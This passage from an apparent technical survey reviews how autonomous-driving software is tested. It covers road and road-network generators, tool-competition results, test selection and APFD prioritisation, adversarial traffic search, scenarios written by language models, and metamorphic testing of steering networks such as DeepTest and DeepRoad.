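Generators that never score how hard a road is to drive did poorly, including Swat in 2021 and EvoMBT in 2022. The score need not come from the simulator, since AmbieGen won using a simplified model of the car. But scoring roads does not guarantee good results. Spirale, a search-based tool, found less than one failure per run, and Deeper found fewer than two in the two-hour setting of 2021.

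CRAG's rate of failures per valid road on DAVE-2 was about twice that of the next tool in 2023 and seven times in 2024. This lead also suggests that a parameter table might help most when the car rarely comes close to leaving its lane. A search then has little to guide it, but a table still sends the tool to differently shaped roads. This explanation is plausible, but only the experiments above could confirm it.

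### Do diverse roads make a car drive differently?

All of this assumes that variety among roads is useful. In 2022, Klikovits and colleagues published their plan for checking this, before analysing the data. The plan covered 47 measures of road diversity. Of these, 45 pair one of nine distances between two roads with one of five ways of combining all the pairwise distances into one number. The other two measure a whole set of roads directly, for example by the area the roads span on the map.

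They also listed properties that a good measure should have. Adding a road should never lower the diversity of a set, and adding a copy of a road already in it should change nothing. The measure should also take far less time to compute than the tests take to run. Common measures, such as the sum or average of the distances between roads, break these rules. If a set has two roads at distance 10, adding a copy of one raises the sum to 20 and lowers the average to 6.7. The contest's 2021 measure doesn't change when a copy is added, but it can fall when a tool adds a new road.

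The finished study by Klikovits and colleagues covers 53 measures and more than 97,000 roads, each with a record of how one of two driving programs drove it. They found a strong correlation between the diversity of the roads in a set and the diversity of the driving. A feature map had the strongest correlation, 0.95, and took very little time to compute. The correlation also held for roads of different lengths, without correcting for length.

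This is good evidence that varied roads exercise a driving program more widely, and it supports the organisers' move from sparseness to feature maps. But the planned method compares randomly drawn sets of various sizes, and a set of 100 roads will usually score higher than a set of 10 on both kinds of diversity. The correlation among sets of the same size would be more informative. Summing distances was also among the best ways of combining them, even though adding copies of a road raises the sum. Random sets contain few copies, whereas an evolutionary search can produce dozens, so a measure that works well on random sets may mislead on evolved ones. Diverse driving also does not guarantee diverse failures, because a set of easy roads can make a car steer in many ways without leaving its lane.

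### Choosing among roads that already exist

The car contests of 2025 and 2026 switched from generating roads to choosing among existing ones. This is useful in regression testing, where developers rerun old tests after changing the software to check that nothing has broken. Running thousands of roads after every change is too slow, since each simulation takes nearly a minute. Test selection picks a subset to run, while test prioritisation keeps the whole set but puts the likely failures first.

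Both contests used SensoDat, a public dataset of roads and the recorded drives on them. Birchler, Kehrer and colleagues (2024) generated the roads with Frenetic, FreneticV and AmbieGen and ran them in BeamNG.tech. The dataset holds 32,580 tests, of which 12,654 failed, with readings from 81 simulated sensors. They set the OOB tolerance at 0.5 to get a fairly even mix of passes and failures. The dataset records the outcome of every test, so a tool can compete without running the simulator.

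*ICST Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025) compared five selection tools with a baseline that picks each test with a probability of one half. The competition gave the tools 80% of each of SensoDat's 36 collections for training and had them select tests from the other 20%. The last column of the table is an estimate. An average collection leaves about 181 tests for selection, of which about 70 fail.

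| Tool | Tests selected | Share of them that failed | Simulation time per failure | Share of all failures found (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITS4SDC | 67.8 | 0.80 | 65 s | 80% |
| DRVN | 14.0 | 0.74 | 73 s | 15% |
| Graph Selector | 72.3 | 0.54 | 116 s | 55% |
| CertiFail | 47.7 | 0.52 | 129 s | 35% |
| DETOUR | 68.4 | 0.47 | 124 s | 45% |
| Random | 88.2 | 0.38 | 156 s | 50% |

The contest did not score tools on the failures they missed, which makes DRVN look better than it was. DRVN was nearly as precise as ITS4SDC but found only a small share of the failures. ITS4SDC is the clear winner on both measures.

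The organisers found no clear difference in diversity, but their measure, the mean curvature of the selected roads, could not have shown one, because a set of identical sharp bends scores higher than a mixture of sharp and gentle ones. *SBFT Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025) describes a second contest that year, which only one tool entered.

ITS4SDC did well because it takes into account the order of a road's bends and straights. Güllü, Shah and Pfahl (2025), in *An LSTM-based Test Selection Method for Self-Driving Cars*, first tried to separate failing from passing roads by summary features such as the number of turns and their average angle. A small sample suggested a difference, but it disappeared with 10,000 tests. A sharp bend near the start is harmless because the car has not yet gained speed, while a mild bend after a long straight can send it off the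 road. They therefore represented each road as a list of angles and lengths and gave it to a long short-term memory network, a type of neural network that reads a sequence step by step. The network reads the road in both directions because BeamNG.AI slows down for bends it has not yet reached.

In 2026 the task was to put whole suites in order. Aryan and colleagues scored each order by the average percentage of faults detected (APFD). For n tests of which m fail, with the failures at positions T₁ to T_m, it is

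APFD = 1 − (T₁ + … + T_m) / (n × m) + 1 / (2n)

If four of ten tests fail and those four run first, their positions add up to 10 and the score is 1 − 10/40 + 0.05 = 0.80. If they run last, the score is 0.20. A random order averages 0.50. When m of n tests fail, the best possible score is 1 − m/(2n), so it depends on the share that fail. In SensoDat that share is 39%, and a perfect order would average about 0.81.

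ITEP4SDC, the only entrant in the SBFT contest, averaged 0.79 against 0.50 for random order. That average covers only 5,941 of the 41,600 suites, because the tool failed to order the other 35,659. If a developer ran those in random order, the overall average would be only about 0.54.

*ICST Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Starace and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer tools. RoadFury scored 0.80, RTE4SDC 0.77 and KSERESNET 0.62, and all three ordered every suite. EagleSemble scored 0.78 on the 14.5% of suites it ordered, but including the failed suites by the same calculation lowers its score to about 0.54, below KSERESNET's.

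RoadFury's score of 0.80 is almost the highest possible, but it should be treated with some caution. The organisers withheld the test suites from entrants but drew them from SensoDat, which has been public since 2024, so a tool trained on SensoDat may already have seen the roads it had to order. Testing on new roads would show how much of the score comes from memorisation.

The contests also leave out the software change that makes regression testing hard, because their recorded outcomes come from drives made before any change. A developer needs to know which roads the changed version will fail on, and a tool that has learned the old version's weaknesses could give low priority to roads that expose new ones.

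## Road networks, traffic and scenarios written from descriptions

Most of the generators described so far vary a road's geometry (the shape of its curve) but not its topology (how roads, lanes and junctions connect).

A test on a single curved road cannot expose several kinds of error. With one lane, no junctions and no traffic, a car cannot choose the wrong lane, take the wrong exit or fail to give way. Suppose a car has to turn left in 300 metres on a road with two lanes in its direction. If it does not move into the left lane in time, it will miss the turn or cut across another car. Testing this takes a second lane, a junction and a destination that requires the turn. It also takes a different oracle, because a car can take the wrong exit from a junction without leaving its lane.

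Some driving errors build up over a long route. Li, Chen and colleagues argue in *RoadWeaver* (2026) that short tests may not reveal wrong lane choices, route deviations and broken traffic rules. In *Simulative Performance Analysis of an AD Function with Road Network Variation* (2023), Becker, Küppers and Eckstein varied the road network instead of the surrounding traffic and found that this also changed how well a driving function performed.

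### Building a road network

One way to build a road network is to join ready-made parts. *Automatic Map Generation for Autonomous Driving System Testing* describes a tool that generates varied junctions and connects them in a grid. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024) object in *ROADGEN* that such tools use only straight roads and junctions. Their tool has eight component types: straight road, curve, lane switch (where the number of lanes changes), fork, T-intersection, four-way intersection, U-shaped road and roundabout. Each component has a length, lane width, starting point, direction, lane-marking style and one to six lanes. Varying the lane counts and markings gives 242 templates.

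RoadGen starts with one component and lists its open ends. It takes an open end and decides at random whether to extend it, though it always extends the last one left. To extend an end, it picks the template it has used least among those that fit. If the new part would overlap the existing network, it tries the next least-used template. It stops once the network has the required number of components, which was between four and eight in the experiments.

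RoadGen then removes networks with duplicate topology. It treats two networks as duplicates if they contain the same types of connection, regardless of how many of each. For example, RoadGen would keep only one of these two networks: an intersection with three straight roads attached, and a chain of intersection, road, intersection, road. The second has an extra intersection, but both contain only connections between an intersection and a straight road.

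In 24 hours, RoadGen produced 400 to 580 distinct networks of each size, only 3.9% more than a version that chose and joined parts at random. Preferring little-used parts helped more with coverage, as RoadGen used all 242 templates within 1.24 hours on average, while the random version took 7.75 hours. Yang and colleagues then checked a sample of the networks. Between 92% and 96% compiled, depending on size, and Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving stack, could plan routes on all the networks that compiled. The researchers did not count driving failures.

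RoadWeaver instead learns what road networks look like from about 58,000 map samples of 144 cities. Each sample covers 2 by 2 kilometres and comes from OpenStreetMap, a free map database. RoadWeaver begins with a skeleton of the main roads. Li and colleagues turn each training map into a grid that records where the roads are, which way they run and where they meet, then compress it into a smaller grid of symbols. A neural network learns to fill in missing symbols from the others, so it can later produce a whole new grid. The user can set the road density and how grid-like, radial or irregular the layout should be.

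The program then grows smaller roads outwards from the skeleton, step by step, along or across the nearby main roads. A growing road stops when it leaves the map, reaches its maximum length or comes close to another road, which it joins. The program reconnects loose ends and deletes any pieces still cut off from the network. Finally, it gives each road its lanes, adds connecting lanes through the junctions and records which lane leads into which.

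Li and colleagues report a reachability of 99.8%, which is the share of pairs of points in a network that a valid path connects. The figure is high partly because the program has already deleted disconnected pieces. RoadGen scores 100% in the same comparison because it only adds parts to an existing network.

About 85% of the points in RoadWeaver's networks lie on a loop. None do in RoadGen's, because RoadGen attaches each new part at one end and never closes a circuit. Without loops, only one route connects any two places, so a tester cannot check which route a planner chooses or how it finds another way after missing a turn.

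RoadWeaver is also faster, at 1.39 to 3.50 seconds per map, while RoadGen took about 50 seconds for small maps and 370 for large ones. Li and colleagues loaded 100 RoadWeaver maps into Tactics2D, a lightweight simulator, and its built-in route planner found a path in 98.7% of 1,000 tasks. All of these figures measure the quality of the maps, and because Li and colleagues did not test a driving system on them, nobody knows how many failures the maps would expose.

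Unlike RoadGen and RoadWeaver, AsFault uses driving results to choose the next network. However, its score is the car's distance from the lane centre, so the search does not favour junctions where the car fails to give way. No study seems to search over topology with a full driving stack and score junction errors. Usually, the tester supplies the road network and the program searches over what happens on it, as in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

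### Searching over the other vehicles

Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *AV-FUZZER*, keep the road fixed and change how the other vehicles drive. A test specifies when each of them speeds up, slows down or changes lane. The search minimises a score called the safety potential:

δ = d_safe − d_stop

δ is d_safe − d_stop, where d_safe is how far the car can travel without hitting anything and d_stop is how far it needs to stop with the hardest comfortable braking. At 15 m/s (54 km/h) and a deceleration of 3 m/s², stopping takes 15² / (2 × 3) = 37.5 metres. With 50 metres clear ahead, δ is 12.5 metres. If another vehicle cuts in and leaves only 30 metres, δ falls to −7.5 metres, and the car has to brake harder than is comfortable.

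A genetic algorithm searches for manoeuvres that lower this score. When it finds a near miss, the program tries many small variations of that scenario. When the scores stop improving, it restarts from scenarios unlike the earlier ones. In 20 hours, AV-Fuzzer found 13 scenarios in which Apollo crashed, and Li and colleagues sorted them into five types. In the same time, random changes found one such scenario, and adaptive stress testing, an existing method, found five.

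*MOSAT* (2022) changes scenarios using both single manoeuvres and larger "motif patterns", which are sequences of manoeuvres likely to challenge the driving system. An example might be overtaking the car and then braking in front of it. MOSAT searches for scenarios that are both dangerous and varied, and it exposed 11 types of violation in Apollo.

A search that scores scenarios by how close they come to a crash tends to repeat itself. Suppose a vehicle cuts in with one metre to spare in one scenario, and in another the car notices a stopped vehicle late but still has eight metres left. The algorithm builds new scenarios from the first, mostly producing more cut-ins, and drops the second before finding out whether it could become a crash. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Conflicts to Collisions*, saw this pattern in AV-Fuzzer. Over 100 consecutive search steps, most of the crashes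 it found were of the same type.

The method searches first for conflicts, then for crashes. A conflict occurs when two vehicles reach the same place within three seconds of each other. Conflicts are much more common than near-crashes, and one scenario can contain several.

Each scenario lists every other vehicle's speed and action in each second, where the action is to go straight, change to the left lane or change to the right lane. In the first stage, a genetic algorithm scores a scenario by its number of conflicts with the car under test, regardless of how close they are. Its main mutations work on pairs of vehicles that reach the same place between 3 and 15 seconds apart. Suppose another vehicle drives at 10 m/s and reaches a point 100 metres ahead after 10 seconds, four seconds after the car under test. Each mutation raises its speed by 1 m/s, so after two mutations it arrives in 8.3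 seconds. This cuts the gap to 2.3 seconds and creates a conflict.

After five rounds, the second stage takes the scenario with the most conflicts and tries to turn them into crashes. It picks the tightest conflict half the time and a random one otherwise, then changes the other vehicle's speed shortly before the meeting point. For example, a vehicle ahead might lose 2 to 6 m/s within a second. If the vehicles share a lane, the program changes only vehicles that are in front, because a driver who hits the car from behind would usually be to blame. The score now rewards short gaps:

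F = [(3 − Δt₁) + … + (3 − Δt_N)] / N + (3 − Δt_min)

Here N is the number of conflicts, Δt₁ to Δt_N are their gaps in seconds, and Δt_min is the smallest gap. Gaps of 0.5, 2 and 2.5 seconds give 1.33 + 2.5 = 3.83. The second term gives extra weight to the most dangerous conflict.

Chen and colleagues compared the tools on Apollo, using one straight road and two other vehicles. Each tool had three runs of 1,600 steps.

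| Average per run | Conflicts first | MOSAT | AV-Fuzzer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 310 | 266 | 302 |
| Types of collision | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| Steps to the first collision | 12 | 7 | 13 |

The new method and AV-Fuzzer found about the same number of collisions, but the new method found twice as many types, which supports the explanation of why distance scores give repetitive results. The new method's lead over MOSAT is much less certain, because its three runs found 9, 12 and 11 types, and the worst run only matched MOSAT's average. Chen and colleagues also sorted the collisions into types by eye.

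Both stages seem to contribute. The method found 7 types without the conflict search, and 4 when the team also replaced the targeted speed changes with random ones.

The straight road also limited what any of the tools could find, since vehicles cannot cross paths there as they do at a junction. When Chen and colleagues ran their method on a whole map of San Francisco with three other vehicles, it averaged 13 types and, across those runs, found four that had never appeared on the straight road. The extra vehicle may explain some of these, but the result still suggests that road topology matters.

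A collision in a traffic test does not always reveal a fault in the driving system, because the search controls the other vehicles and can make one of them ram the car under test. In the experiments of *AdvFuzz* (2024), the car under test caused 87% of the violations found by the AdvFuzz tool, compared with under 13% for the other approaches. A raw collision count can therefore greatly overstate how many faults a tool has found.

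Even when the driving system is at fault, a developer may not be able to tell from the crash what to fix. In *MoDitector*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) checked which module of the Pylot driving stack had erred in failures found by two tools. They could not trace 47 of 98 failures from AV-Fuzzer to a single module, nor 190 of 265 from *BehAVExplor*, which looks for varied behaviour by the car under test.

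Some failures, such as breaking a traffic law, involve no crash. *VioHawk* (2024) represents traffic laws as areas that the car may not enter at a given moment, for example a junction while the light is red, and changes the scenario to try to make the car enter them. The search therefore has a target that doesn't depend on how close the car comes to another vehicle.

### Scenarios from rules, crash reports and plain language

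Traffic rules and crash reports describe situations worth testing, and language models can turn those descriptions into scenarios that a simulator runs. Deng and colleagues built TARGET, which uses GPT-4 to do this for traffic rules. The model fills in a structured description of the weather, road and road users, and other software assembles the scenario. Deng and colleagues used TARGET to make 98 scenarios from the Texas driver handbook, each with the car under test and one other road user.

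Tu and colleagues compared TARGET with their own tool, TrafficComposer, on a benchmark of 120 scenes that they built. They counted the changes needed to turn each tool's structured description of a scene into one written by people. If the correct description has 40 elements and the tool's version needs three changes, the score is 1 − 3/40 = 92.5%. TARGET scored 74.3% and TrafficComposer scored 97.0%. Some of the gap comes from the choice of test, because TARGET takes only text and the benchmark puts many details in a picture. The score measures only how accurately a tool converts its input into a structured description, before any simulation.

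Salsabil and Elbaum (2026), in *TRACE*, rebuild real crashes in the CARLA simulator from the records of NHTSA, the US road safety agency. Their program takes the location from the report, downloads the road layout from OpenStreetMap and converts it for the simulator. It merges separate lane segments into one road, because CARLA otherwise prevents vehicles from crossing solid lines or driving against traffic. The reports do not include the vehicles' starting positions, so a language model infers them from the speeds, angles and sequence of events. If the model places a vehicle off the road or facing the wrong way, the program sends it the error and the model tries again.

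A rebuilt crash must happen within 5 metres of the reported place, with each vehicle turning or going straight as the report describes. The point of impact on each vehicle must also be within two clock positions of the reported one, where 12 o'clock is the front. This check is loose, since a reported hit at the front passes anywhere from 10 to 2 o'clock. Of 100 randomly chosen reports, 35 failed before simulation, 17 of them because the map had features such as overpasses or tunnels. Another 13 produced no crash, leaving 52 verified scenarios.

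Both vehicles in these scenarios follow fixed paths, and Salsabil and Elbaum report no tests in which a driving system controls one of them. Such tests could be difficult, because a system that drives slightly slower than the original driver might reach the crash point after the other vehicle has gone and pass the test without having avoided anything. In the 23 head-on crashes, the system might also meet a vehicle in its own lane that no driver could avoid, and failing the system would then be a false rejection.

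In *Chat2Scenic*, Gao, Miao and colleagues (2026) use a language model to write code in Scenic, a programming language for driving scenarios. They collected 123 descriptions from United Nations vehicle regulations, NHTSA data and a public CARLA benchmark. The model splits each description into the road, the car under test, the other road users, and the starting and ending conditions. It then writes the code for each part in turn, using the earlier code and similar examples as context. In CARLA, 94 of the 123 scripts ran (76%), compared with 37 and 20 for two earlier tools using the same model, Gemini 3 Flash.

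Gao and colleagues then had each script that ran checked by hand against its description, one aspect at a time. The average match was 76%. The road was right in 91% of cases, but the match for moving road users was only 58%, although their behaviour usually decides what a scenario tests. Multiplying the share of scripts that ran by the average match gives an overall accuracy of 58%.

In *PlannerForge* (2026), by Gao, Müller and colleagues, the language model only fills in a form with the place, road types, traffic density, mix of vehicles and duration. Existing programs then fetch the real map and simulate the traffic. This produced executable scenarios for 193 of 200 requests, against 144 for an earlier tool, Scenario Factory 2.0. The form probably gives less control over events, since it can easily describe light traffic at a Munich intersection but not a pedestrian stepping out from behind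 a parked van.

Among these studies, Tu and colleagues give the clearest count of driving failures. They ran six driving systems on their 120 scenarios and found 37 failures, about one in every 20 runs. They also used the scenarios as seeds for two fuzzers, programs that test software by repeatedly varying its inputs. In six hours, the fuzzers found 33% to 124% more failures than with their original seeds. One fuzzer's original seeds had a single other road user and sunny weather, while TrafficComposer's scenes averaged nearly eight road users, so some of that fuzzer's gain may come from heavier traffic.

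*LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation* (2026) combines a language model with search from the start. The model describes traffic rules, and an evolutionary search is used to provoke violations of them. The search concentrates on the parts of the map where a given rule applies and adds vehicles that block the car's lawful options.

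A developer with a failing scenario may want variants of it to check that a repair works. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) uses a language model to write these variants. When the model received only a label for the type of failure, one variant produced a red-light violation, whereas the original fault had led to a collision. A check that the variant runs and makes the car fail would accept it, even though it tests a different fault. Bug2Scenario therefore gives the model the root cause of the original failure and checks that each variant preserves it.

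## Altering the camera image while the correct action stays the same

A recorded camera image comes with the human driver's steering angle, which a model-level test can use as the right answer. But if a program adds rain to the image, the new image has no recorded angle because nobody drove through that scene. Labeling thousands of new images by hand would be slow, and people would often disagree because several slightly different angles are safe.

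Testers get around this with a metamorphic relation, which here is the rule that rain should barely change the steering. The same approach works for a program that computes sines. Even without knowing the true value of sin(1.234), a tester can check that the program gives the same answer for 1.234 and 1.234 + 2π. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong.

### A relation with a tolerance

Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, write a metamorphic relation in this general form:

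R(x₁, x₂, f(x₁), f(x₂)) := ir(x₁, x₂) → or(f(x₁), f(x₂))

f is the system under test, ir and or are relations between two inputs and between their two outputs, and the arrow means "if the first holds, so must the second". For rain, the input relation is that x₂ is x₁ with rain added, and the output relation is |f(x₂) − f(x₁)| ≤ ε, where ε is the tolerance in degrees. A violation is a pair of images that satisfies the input relation but not the output relation.

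The choice of ε matters a great deal. The angles below are invented, and an error of more than 3° counts as dangerous. The tester would not know the correct angles.

| Image | Correct angle | Network, clear | Network, rain | Change due to rain | Error in rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4° | 4.5° | 6° | 1.5° | 2° |
| B | −2° | −1.5° | 5° | 6.5° | 7° |
| C | 0° | −1° | 3.5° | 4.5° | 3.5° |
| D | 0° | 7° | 7.5° | 0.5° | 7.5° |

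With a tolerance of 1°, the test flags A, B and C, but A is a false alarm. With 5°, it flags only B and misses C. With 10°, it flags nothing. A tolerance of 3° happens to sort these three correctly, but no sensible tolerance catches D, because the network's output is already just as wrong in clear weather and the rain hardly changes it.

### DeepTest: simple filters and a relaxed relation

*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) tested Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, three networks that steer from camera images and that came second, third and sixth in the Udacity challenge.

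DeepTest can change recorded images in nine ways. A brightness change adds a constant to every pixel, and a contrast change multiplies every pixel by a constant. Blurring mixes each pixel with its neighbours. Four geometric changes shift, scale, shear or rotate the image to imitate a different camera position. The fog and rain effects combine Photoshop filters.

Tian and colleagues thought that requiring identical angles would raise too many false alarms, since the networks already differ somewhat from the human driver on unaltered images. They used this relation instead:

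(θ̂ᵢ − θₜᵢ)² ≤ λ · MSE_orig

θ̂ᵢ is the human driver's angle for original image i, θₜᵢ is the network's angle for the changed image, MSE_orig is the network's mean squared error on the original images, and λ is a number the tester picks. Strictly speaking, this compares the network with the driver and not with its own earlier output. It would therefore catch image D, but it works only where someone has recorded the driver's steering.

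The limit is quite generous. The networks' steering angles run from −1 to 1, where 1 stands for 25°. If the published squared errors are on that scale, Chauffeur's is 0.06, so λ = 5 allows a squared error of 0.30, which is an error of about 0.55, or nearly 14°. Epoch's squared error is 0.10, so its angle may be almost 18° off. By comparison, Ul Haq and colleagues accepted an average error of 2.5°. The rule also allows the largest errors for the least accurate network.

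The number of failures depends heavily on λ, as these counts over all three networks show.

| λ | Single simple changes | Fog | Rain | Combined changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 1,148 |
| 3 | 2,414 | 5,452 | 1,483 | 930 |
| 5 | 330 | 4,448 | 741 | 820 |
| 10 | 3 | 2,801 | 63 | 597 |

Tian and colleagues report the λ = 5 row, which totals 6,339 failures. (Their text swaps the rain and fog figures, but both of their tables match the figures here.) Rain failures almost disappear as the limit loosens, while a third of the fog failures remain at λ = 10, so the fog filter must have caused much larger errors than the rain filter. Fog on the Rambo network alone accounts for 4,112 of the 6,339 failures.

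In the column for simple changes, DeepTest also requires the network's mean squared error on the changed images to stay within 0.03 of its error on the originals. This sensibly removes cases such as a 30° rotation, which alters the correct steering by an unknown amount. But the condition cannot distinguish a change that alters the correct steering from one that the network handles badly. If a slightly brighter image threw off the steering nearly every time, DeepTest would discard that setting, even though the failure would be especially useful to find.

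The team then reviewed the reported failures and judged 130 of them, about 2%, to be false alarms. For the simple changes, they judged 27 of 330, or 8%, to be false alarms. They acknowledge that this judgement is subjective.

They also retrained Epoch on a random two thirds of the foggy and rainy images and tested it on the rest. Its error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. All of these images came from one recorded drive, and neighbouring video frames are almost identical, so many test images probably had a near-copy in the training set. The result is good evidence that a network can learn to cope with these filters, but much weaker evidence about how it would cope with real fog.

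### DeepRoad: learned snow and heavy rain

*DeepRoad* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2018) objected that DeepTest's weather looked fake. DeepTest drew lines over a dry scene for rain, and dimmed the image and mixed in a smoke-like effect for fog. When a network fails on such an image, the tester cannot tell whether the failure comes from the network or from the unrealistic image. Simple filters cannot reproduce snow, because it changes the road and the trees in different ways.

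Like WOGAN, DeepRoad uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains a generator against a second network, but DeepRoad generates images instead of roads. Its GAN, a published method called UNIT, also has an encoder for each kind of weather. The encoders compress sunny and snowy scenes into a shared code, so DeepRoad can make a sunny image snowy by encoding it and then decoding it with the snow generator. Training also penalises differences between an image and the result of converting it to snow and back, which encourages the generator to keep the road in the same place. UNIT does not need photographs of the same road in both kinds of weather, so Zhang and colleagues could take 1,000 frames of heavy snow and 1,000 of hard rain from YouTube videos, and the sunny images from Udacity's highway recordings.

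They first required the network to give exactly the same steering angle for both images. They then relaxed this to an error bound and counted the images on which the two angles differed by more than that bound, which needs no human labels. They tested the Udacity networks Chauffeur, Autumn and Rwightman.

| Weather | Network | Over 10° | Over 20° | Over 30° | Over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
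| Snow | Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Snow | Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Rain | Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain | Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rain | Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

Rwightman had ranked below the other two in the Udacity challenge, yet it was by far the most consistent here. Accuracy in sunshine was evidently a poor predictor of behaviour in bad weather. Consistency doesn't show that a network drives well, though, because one that always steered straight ahead would have no violations.

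In rain, every image that changed Autumn's steering by more than 10° also changed it by more than 40°, which looks more like a general failure than a set of separate mistakes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn suffers because it keeps no memory of earlier images. Another possible cause is that Autumn steers from optical flow, the apparent motion between successive frames. If a program draws the weather frame by frame, the texture may flicker in a way that registers as motion, so an altered image can look fine by itself and still be unrealistic as part of a video. Rambo, which did very badly in DeepTest's fog, also works from differences between successive images.

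### When the correct action does change

Both tools assume that the correct steering stays the same, or nearly so. This holds for moderate changes in brightness, because the road's shape and the car's position are unchanged and a human would steer the same way. It fails only when the image becomes so dark or bright that the lane is no longer visible.

Shifting the image can change the correct steering angle, because a camera also sees a shifted scene when the car is off-centre, and an off-centre car should steer back. NVIDIA's team trained DAVE-2 on this principle. A network that had learned to do this well would change its angle on a shifted image, and a test that expects the same angle would count that as a failure. DeepTest shifted images by up to 100 pixels and rotated them by up to 30°.

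Snow leaves the road's shape unchanged but reduces grip. If it lowers the friction coefficient from 0.8 on dry asphalt to 0.2, the highest speed at which a car can take a bend with a 50-metre radius falls from about 71 km/h to about 36 km/h. The correct speed therefore changes, even though the correct steering may be much the same. DeepRoad checks only steering, so a system that steered perfectly but entered the snowy bend at 70 km/h would pass the test, even though the car would slide off the road.

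This problem comes from the particular relation, since metamorphic testing does not require the outputs to be equal. For speed, a tester could require that the car drive no faster in snow than on the same road when dry. If the image is mirrored, the steering angle should change sign, but this relation also needs care because mirroring moves a car from the right-hand lane to the left-hand one.

### What should guide the choice of changes

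Nine kinds of change, each with several strengths, give too many combinations to try them all, so DeepTest searches through them, using neuron coverage as the score. Neuron coverage, which *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced, is the share of a network's internal units that at least one test image activates above some threshold. It is modeled on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. Code coverage is no use for a network, because a handful of images runs every line. In *DeepXplore*'s experiments, a few inputs reached 100% code coverage but less than 34% neuron coverage.

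DeepTest takes an image, applies two changes of random strength, and keeps the result if it activates units that no earlier image did. On later attempts it tries the successful changes first. After a set number of failed attempts it moves on to the newest image it kept, so changes accumulate. Starting from 100 images, this raised coverage of Chauffeur's image-reading part from 46% to 88% with 254 new images. Applying the changes one at a time reached 75% with 7,000 images.

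The search is good at raising coverage, but there was little original evidence on whether higher coverage finds more faults. Tian and colleagues showed that coverage varies with the steering angle, with a correlation of 0.78 for Epoch but only about −0.1 for the other two networks. These correlations relate coverage to which way the network steers, not to whether it steers correctly.

Later studies mostly found evidence against the value of coverage. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found a weak negative correlation (−0.16 to −0.29) across networks between neuron coverage and a standard estimate of robustness. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers an explanation for the earlier successes. Adversarial examples, inputs with small deliberate changes that fool a network, occur throughout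 the space that coverage criteria divide up, so a search aimed at them will find faults whatever its coverage.

*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest of these tests. The team took two standard methods for making adversarial examples and added a term that raises coverage by rewarding even activation across a layer. They built 2,095 test suites for eight networks, including two versions of DAVE-2 running on Udacity images. Of 64 correlations between coverage and attack success rate, only 2 were strong and positive, and 33 were negative. As the team increased the weight on coverage from zero to its maximum, the average attack success rate fell from 65% to 35%.

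Small pixel changes differ from the rain that DeepTest adds, so this experiment does not test DeepTest directly. Harel-Canada and colleagues therefore also ran DeepTest's own code, and again found no strong positive link between coverage and faults. Many of the driving images it produced were completely white but kept their original steering labels. The settings that Tian and colleagues list may explain why. Adding 100 to every pixel and then multiplying by 3 gives even a black pixel a value of 300, above the maximum of 255. The white images also cast doubt on the estimate of 2% false alarms, at least for combined changes.

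A more basic objection is that activating every unit is a strange goal. If one unit responds to vehicles and another to stop signs, a single image containing both objects activates both units, so the tester never has to try an image with only a vehicle.

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) confirmed that coverage-driven generation finds fewer defects than methods that follow the network's gradients, the directions in which small input changes alter the output most. But retraining with the gradient methods did not repair the defects that the coverage-driven method had found, so the two seem to find different defects and coverage still has some value.

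Newer coverage criteria have not settled the matter. In *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) show that a leading one, neural coverage, which measures how widely the units' outputs spread, can fall when a tester adds tests. If two images give a unit outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100, and adding two images with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. The criterion's designers avoid this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. Kim and colleagues saw differences of up to 10% across 20 shuffles of the same images. They argue that coverage is not the ability to reveal faults, since a suite made up only of odd cases may find many faults but cover little. They recommend comparing criteria on real or planted faults. In *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*,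 Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 89 papers and still list the link between coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem.

The more direct approach is to score an altered image by how much it changes the driving. Suppose the tolerance is 5° and fog strength runs from 0 to 1. The steering angle changes by 2° at strength 0.4 and by 9° at 0.8. Trying 0.6 gives 6°, and 0.5 gives 4°, so the weakest fog that violates the relation lies between 0.5 and 0.6. Finding this range takes four evaluations of the network. It is more useful than a yes or no, because failing in thin fog is worse than failing only in thick fog.

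*A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020) trains a GAN to produce fog that looks plausible and also pushes the steering away from the correct angle. The average deviation was nearly one radian (57°). DeepRoad's generator is trained only to make realistic weather.

A search that only maximises the steering change will drift towards an image in which nothing is visible, so it needs a limit on the strength of the change or a penalty for unrealistic images. Yousefizadeh and colleagues' CoCoMagic uses such a penalty, although it changes the simulated scene, not the finished image. It evolves a population of driving scenarios and a population of changes, such as different weather or an added pedestrian, and scores only pairs of one scenario and one change. The score is the difference between how badly two versions of the same driving system violate the relations, which makes it useful for checking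 a software update. The scenarios start from recorded runs, and the penalty grows as they move away from those runs. On Interfuser, a driving system that runs in CARLA, CoCoMagic found more distinct severe differences than the baseline searches.

### The 2025 benchmark of image perturbations

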